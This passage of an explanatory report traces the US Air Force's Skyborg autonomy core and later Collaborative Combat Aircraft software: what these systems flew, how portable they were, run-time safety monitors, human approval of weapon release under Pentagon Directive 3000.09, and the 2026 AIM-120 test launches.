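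According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the autonomy software that flew the X-62A in December 2022 came from two other programmes, its own Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO) and Air Combat Evolution (ACE), run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023) reported that one AI system flew the aircraft on 9 December, and that less than two hours later it took off again under the other. ACE practised close-range dogfights against simulated opponents, while AACO worked on basic flying, navigation and simulated fights beyond visual range.

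There is no public evidence that the ACS ever flew the X-62A. Some of the confusion comes from the word "core", which reporters and officials used for any autonomy package the aircraft could load. Maj. Gen. Evan Dertien, who commanded the Air Force Test Center, said in September 2022 that the X-62A had received an "autonomy core kind of brain". At the same event, DefenseScoop asked Pringle which aircraft would receive the ACS next, and Pringle declined to name any candidates.

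The Valkyrie flight of 25 July 2023 also used AACO's software. The Air Force Research Laboratory called the three-hour sortie the first flight of its machine-learning algorithms on that aircraft. The algorithms had matured in simulation and on the X-62A, so AACO also moved its work from one aircraft to another. But its engineers did this by training an AI agent to fly the Valkyrie rather than by loading an unchanged software release.

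It is unclear whether an MQ-20 flight that same month used the ACS or a descendant of it. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Advances Ecosystem for Autonomously Operational UCAV* describes a government-furnished autonomy core that the company had "enhanced", but "government-furnished" is too general to identify the core. Another supplier, Scientific Systems Company, added area-search software that calculated trajectories, which the core translated into routes the aircraft could fly. If the core was the ACS or a descendant, this would be the best public evidence that outside suppliers could add modules to it.

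### Flying with crewed aircraft

According to the announcements of April, June and October 2021, crewed aircraft would team directly with several ACS-controlled aircraft in later flights. The contract options announced in August 2021 were meant to fund such demonstrations, but no public account describes one. An airborne station monitored the Mako during the April test but did not fly a mission with it.

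The only published teaming flight of 2021 involved two uncrewed MQ-20s. In November 2022, however, Baldwin told an online audience that the previous year's flights had shown the portability of collaborative autonomy "between the manned and the crewed and the uncrewed vehicles", according to DefenseScoop. This could suggest that the software had also run on crewed aircraft, but the quoted sentence is garbled.

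Crewed fighters have since flown with drones, using software that the published accounts do not identify as the ACS:

- In an exercise announced in July 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two Valkyries, according to Hodges (2025), in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*. Hodges did not name the autonomy software.
- On 17 October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 that ran General Atomics' own mission autonomy, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit*.
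- In February 2026 an F-22 and an MQ-20 flew together with "government reference autonomy software", in the words of ASDNews' *GA-ASI and USAF Demo Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026).
- In May 2026 General Atomics announced a similar test with an F-35. The MQ-20 used the company's TacACE software, which follows the government's reference architecture, according to European Security & Defence's *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026).

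The kind of flight that Skyborg promised is therefore possible, but the Air Force has not shown that the ACS achieved it.

### Several autonomy packages on one aircraft

In 2021 the Air Force ran the same software on different aircraft. In 2026 it tried running different software on a single CCA prototype, using A-GRA, the government-owned interface standard.

In its first announcement, on 12 February 2026, the Air Force said that Collins was testing its software on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and that Shield AI was paired with Anduril's YFQ-44A. Collins's package, Sidekick, controlled its aircraft for more than four hours while a person on the ground sent commands, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Because each package was paired with only one aircraft, these pairings do not show that either package can be moved to another. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force validates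 open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* nevertheless presents the work as a demonstration that mission software can be separated from a particular aircraft.

In a better test later that month, the YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's Hivemind and then switched to Anduril's own Lattice software without landing. Anduril reported that Lattice carried out the same test points. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* credits A-GRA's separation of mission autonomy from flight autonomy, which let the operators change the mission software while the flight software kept the aircraft in the air. A 2026 briefing by the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center confirms that mission autonomy from Shield AI, RTX and Anduril has flown on CCA aircraft.

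The same article is less clear about whether each package has flown on both prototypes. It reports that Sidekick and Hivemind have both flown aircraft from General Atomics and Anduril, but Shield AI's Ben Bradley told the magazine that the Air Force had paired Hivemind with Anduril for flight tests, and that Hivemind flew General Atomics' CCA aircraft in simulation. Hivemind has flown the older MQ-20, several Kratos drones and a helicopter, a wider range than the ACS is known to have flown. The magazine paraphrased Bradley as saying that integration with a new aircraft takes "just weeks", but this is a supplier's estimate without published labour or cost figures.

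The early CCA flights also tested fairly simple skills. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, whose unit is developing ways to use the aircraft, compared the software to a student pilot who must first show they can stay in their assigned space and avoid other aircraft. The mid-flight software change is strong evidence that mission software can be replaced, but weaker evidence that the replacements would perform equally well in combat.

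The use of Hivemind and Lattice on the YFQ-44A is not evidence that the ACS was modular, because neither program is the ACS and both connected to the aircraft through a standard that the ACS is not known to have used. Col. Helfrich traced the Air Force's interest in autonomy back to Skyborg, but later success with the same idea cannot show how well the earlier software worked. Skyborg's final demonstration, which the Air Force planned for 2023, might have shown this. Baldwin said it would show different applications running on the ACS and the architecture that made them portable, but no public report shows that the demonstration took place.

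## What the software was to do and what people were to decide

The Air Force wanted the ACS to fly an aircraft safely, avoid hazards, assess enemy threats and help to decide how to respond. The published tests covered little beyond safe flight. The 2021 flights tested basic flying and coordination between two drones.

### How far each function got

In its March 2019 request to industry, the laboratory said it wanted Skyborg to "compose and select independently among different courses of action", Military & Aerospace Electronics reported. It desired, but did not require, that Skyborg take off, return, and avoid other aircraft, terrain, obstacles and dangerous weather without human help. The laboratory also wanted people with little engineering or piloting experience to be able to operate the aircraft.

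The laboratory left collision avoidance optional and did not explain why, but it wanted technology that could enter service quickly. A prototype can fly safely without collision avoidance if controllers keep other aircraft out of the test area.

The Air Force Research Laboratory added combat functions in its 2021 fact sheet. Skyborg would detect possible threats in the air and on the ground, work out how near and how dangerous they were, and identify ways to strike or evade enemy aircraft. One passage describes the software giving this information to a pilot, who then decides, while another describes it making decisions itself. The laboratory did not explain which functions were meant to inform a pilot and which were meant for the software's own decisions.

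The Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), a Pentagon service that collects technical research, described a further step in which the drones could fire at targets that human pilots had designated.

| Function | Status in Air Force or Pentagon descriptions | Public evidence that the ACS did it in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Follow navigation commands, react to geo-fences, stay within flight limits | Tested from the first flight | Yes, on two types of aircraft in 2021 |
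| Coordinate with another drone | Tested in October 2021 | Yes, with two MQ-20s |
| Avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and bad weather | Desired in 2019, not required | None |
| Take off and return autonomously | Desired in 2019, not required | None |
| Detect threats, judge danger, identify options | Described in the 2021 fact sheet | None |
| Fire at targets that people designate | Described by DSIAC | None |

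At the CCA briefing in November 2022, Jobe called automatic take-off and landing "a pretty simple behavior", according to the U.S. Air Force transcript, and was confident about automatic route and fuel planning. However, he was describing what CCA could do and did not attribute these abilities to the ACS.

### From playbooks to team decisions

Pringle said in Mayer's 2020 announcement that Skyborg's technologies would range from "simple play-book algorithms to advanced team decision making", but did not define either term.

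A playbook algorithm is probably a set of responses that engineers write in advance. One response might be to turn away, descend and alert the pilot if the aircraft detects a missile site within 40 km. The software only has to recognise the situation and carry out the matching response.

To make decisions for a team, software has to compare options for several aircraft at once. Suppose drone A is 10 km from one search area and 20 km from another, while drone B is 15 km from the first and 35 km from the second. If A goes to the first area and B to the second, they fly 45 km in total, compared with 35 km if they swap. Software can find the better plan by adding up the distances for each possible assignment.

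Software can be autonomous without machine learning, and neither example needs it. In machine learning, software derives its behaviour from data or repeated practice instead of from rules that engineers wrote. Pringle mentioned AI separately, saying the programme would have "on-ramp opportunities" to add it. DSIAC expected Skyborg to use machine learning, but conventional software could have done everything the Air Force reported from the 2021 flights.

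The Air Force Research Laboratory was interested in machine learning from the start. Maj. Ryan Carr, of its Aerospace Systems Directorate, told the laboratory's press office in 2019 that results from the gaming industry had inspired the team. Carr wanted to learn early how to fly safely with such software.

### Keeping the software within its limits

Duquette, the laboratory engineer who called Skyborg a "vessel" for AI, described two ways to do this in the same 2019 release.

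Engineers can guarantee certain behaviours at design time by using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving facts about a program. They can prove, for example, that the software will never command a bank steeper than 60 degrees. The proof covers every input their model allows, including ones no tester would think to try, but not conditions the model leaves out, such as a damaged wing.

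Duquette thought it more practical to assess the software's behaviour at run time. Under run-time assurance, the autonomy software proposes a manoeuvre and a separate monitor predicts the aircraft's path. If the path is safe, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise, a simple backup controller takes over, perhaps levelling the wings or turning away, and returns control to the autonomy software when the danger has passed.

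Duquette wanted to learn what assurance would let the programme "mix high and low criticality". Software is highly critical if its failure could destroy the aircraft. If the monitor and backup controller are reliable, engineers can reserve their strictest checks for those two parts and change the complicated planning software more freely. They can also use design-time proofs on the monitor because it is much simpler than the software it checks.

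The laboratory cited automatic collision-avoidance systems as part of the groundwork for Skyborg. One of these, already in service on F-16s, takes control and pulls the aircraft up when the pilot is about to fly into the ground.

A geo-fence shows how early an override must act. In this example, which uses illustrative figures rather than a documented ACS design, an aircraft flies straight towards a boundary at 200 metres per second, and its backup manoeuvre is a level turn at 45 degrees of bank.

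1. The turn radius is v²/(g tan φ) = 200²/(9.81 × 1), or about 4.1 km. The aircraft travels that far towards the boundary before it is flying parallel to it.
2. If the monitor and the aircraft take 2 seconds to begin the turn, the aircraft covers another 200 × 2 = 400 metres.
3. The override must therefore begin about 4.5 km before the boundary.

A tailwind of 20 metres per second would add roughly 0.7 km, so engineers need a safety margin large enough to keep the aircraft from crossing the boundary but small enough that the monitor does not interrupt safe manoeuvres. The Air Force did not report whether the ACS reacted to geo-fences through a separate monitor or through its ordinary route planning.

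Run-time assurance works best for limits on things a computer can measure, such as position, speed and height. A monitor for the rule "attack only hostile aircraft" is much harder to build. It would have to identify the aircraft, probably with the same sensors as the software it was checking, so both could make the same mistake. A monitor could more easily block any launch that a person had not approved, but only if the Air Force required such approval.

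### Rules set in advance and approval of each strike

A person is in the loop if the software cannot act without that person's approval. A person is on the loop if the software can act by itself while the person supervises and can intervene. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) gives the example of air-defence systems in automatic mode, which respond to threats by themselves while operators watch and can abort an attack.

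According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's fact sheet, Skyborg would "make decisions based on established rules of engagement set by manned teammates", and field tests would verify that it stayed within the constraints set in mission planning. The fact sheet implies that people remain in command because they set the rules and the software chooses only among actions that the rules allow.

Fighter pilots do not normally set rules of engagement, however. Maj. James Hurley, an F-15 pilot, explains in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (2026) that planners develop the rules with legal experts and pass them down to tactical leaders. The laboratory may have meant the "manned teammates" to set narrower limits for each mission, but it did not elaborate.

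Setting rules in advance also differs from approving each strike. Suppose a rule permits an attack on any aircraft that enters a certain area and does not answer an identification signal. The person who wrote it may not have thought of an airliner with a broken transponder, but someone who had to approve the attack might notice that the aircraft was flying steadily along an airline route.

Commanders already let human pilots fire under rules set in advance. According to Hurley, this works because commanders trust pilots to interpret their intent, weigh the context and adapt when circumstances change. In Hurley's view, AI-enabled weapons lack the ethical reasoning this requires, which suggests that the practice may not work for software. That would weaken an argument the Air Force could make from the practice, that software needs no closer control than pilots do.

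Speed makes supervision harder still. In 2020 Mayer described a future system that "adapts, orients, and decides at machine speed", which would be an advantage in combat. But two jets flying towards each other, each at 250 metres per second, close 5 km in ten seconds. In that time a pilot on the loop, who is also flying a fighter, would have to notice what the drone was about to do, judge whether it was right and, if not, stop it.

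If the software must wait for approval, the pilot has time to think, but the drone reacts more slowly. Approval also requires a working radio link, and the Air Force wanted autonomy partly so that drones could keep operating when an enemy cut that link. A drone that lost contact could either hold its fire or rely on permission it had received earlier. The Air Force has not published which the ACS was to do.

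### The assurances officials gave

The Air Force Research Laboratory said in its fact sheet that Skyborg "will not replace human pilots" but would give them information for quick decisions. Roper had predicted in 2019 that pilots would fly their own aircraft and "quarterback a team of planes", as Air & Space's *My Wingman is an AI* reported. Both statements keep a pilot in the formation, but Roper's comparison suggests that the pilot would direct the other planes without approving their every move.

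DSIAC came closer to an answer, citing an Air Force policy that people are always responsible for lethal decisions. A commander can be responsible for an attack without knowing about it beforehand, so responsibility alone is a weaker safeguard than requiring a person's approval. DSIAC also described drones firing at targets that humans had designated, which is a stronger safeguard because a person chooses the target.

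Officials gave firmer assurances in November 2022, but these concerned CCA, not the ACS. Brig. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, then the Air Force's director of strategic plans, promised that there would be "a person that consents to weapons coming off an airplane". He imagined a pilot sorting possible targets with the words "live, live, die", according to DefenseScoop's *'Live, live, die'*. Jobe said the service was not talking about "'Terminator' Skyborg autonomy" and would not let a robot go out and "just start shooting at things". He thought some non-kinetic attacks, which can include electronic warfare and cyberattacks, might need approval too.

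The two accounts of the briefing differ on whether Jobe promised a human "in" or "on" the loop when weapons were involved. The official transcript, which the Air Force edited for accuracy, length and clarity, quotes him as saying "in the loop for the foreseeable future", while DefenseScoop quoted him as saying "on the loop". In both accounts, he added shortly afterwards that a person would be "in or on the loop". Taken literally, "in or on the loop" would allow a drone to fire unless someone stopped it, which Kunkel's promise of consent would rule out.

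The officials had not decided how a pilot would give consent. Kunkel and Jobe suggested a button or a mark on a screen. Jobe said F-22 and F-35 pilots and air battle managers had already directed simulated CCA through air-to-air intercepts, including missile shots. He did not report how quickly they made decisions or how often they made mistakes.

### What Pentagon policy requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and it does not ban autonomous ones. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if a person supervises it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person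 has selected.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) and the Department of Defense's summary of it set several requirements for both kinds:

- The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off.
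- The weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions.
- The people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

A commander could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" by approving each launch, by choosing a target and leaving the timing to software, or by limiting the area, period and type of target for a weapon that then selects targets itself. The phrase does not require a person to approve every shot. A defensive system facing many missiles at once may be useful only with the last of the three options. Kunkel's promise therefore went further than the directive, and the Air Force could abandon it without necessarily breaking the directive.

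The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Little about these reviews is public. According to DefenseScoop (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. It is not publicly known whether officials considered the ACS for review. The software may not have needed review, since there is no public evidence that it controlled a weapon.

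A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. As of early December, there is no clear public evidence that the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text may still be in force.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision and asked what protections would remain if the Pentagon shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). There was also disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions.

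That June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed the bill, the Pentagon could no longer drop the standard by itself, but the standard would still not require a person to approve each shot.

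### The missile tests of 2026

On 15 July 2026, according to Air Force Materiel Command's listing, the Air Force announced the first missile launch from a CCA. The test probably took place on 10 July, judging by the identification code of the official photograph. Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", a simulated aircraft.

Accounts differ on whether the missile was live. An Air Force spokesperson described it as inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, thought it looked live because it had the coloured bands that mark an explosive warhead and fuel.

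In its announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center restated the Air Force's policy that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator could decide to release one. White, who by then oversaw major weapons programmes for the Pentagon, said the tests showed that CCA could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

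The two statements are compatible if a person authorises the shot and the aircraft then carries out steps such as moving into position and passing target data to the missile. UK Defence Journal described the arrangement in much this way. But "pilot-defined parameters" could also mean that a pilot specifies an area and a type of target and the software chooses what to attack. The 2023 directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets a person has selected, and as autonomous if it selects targets itself. The Air Force did not publish the parameters or say how long before launch the operator gave approval.

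A second CCA, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay in November, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026). *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that it also aimed at a digital target. Earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely, according to an Air Force statement quoted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). The tests are good evidence that an operator can command a launch, but poor evidence that an operator could recognise a mistaken target in time, because neither involved a real aircraft that someone had to identify.

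### Would human approval be enough?

In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected conditions from the AI company Anthropic that barred the use of its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called this a clear sign that the Pentagon was "unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards". The dispute is only indirect evidence about CCA, since a department can refuse a supplier's restrictions without planning to do what they forbid. But it adds to the concern that the Air Force's promises are policies that later officials could change.

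Even if the policy lasts, approval can become a formality. Hayhurst and colleagues cite several friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot air-defence system. Patriot had a human in the loop, but operators trusted it so much that it became fully autonomous in practice. Poor understanding of the system, inadequate training and too little time to think also contributed to such incidents.

Hurley offers the strongest reply, which is to divide the work between people and software before the mission begins. Planners could let a CCA contribute sensor data to help identify an aircraft, but only humans could declare it hostile or give clearance to fire. Humans would also make choices with wider consequences, such as how much risk to accept. Hurley rejects the idea of human-machine "teaming" because it implies shared responsibility, and prefers to treat AI as an aid to a person who remains responsible.

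This division would answer the objection to rules set in advance, because a person would judge each target. It would only partly solve the Patriot problem, since a pilot who usually accepts the drone's identification may also accept a wrong one. Hayhurst and colleagues argue that to prevent this, operators must understand how the targeting system works, know enough about the situation and be able to question the machine's choice. A pilot directing five drones would have to do this for each one while flying a fighter.
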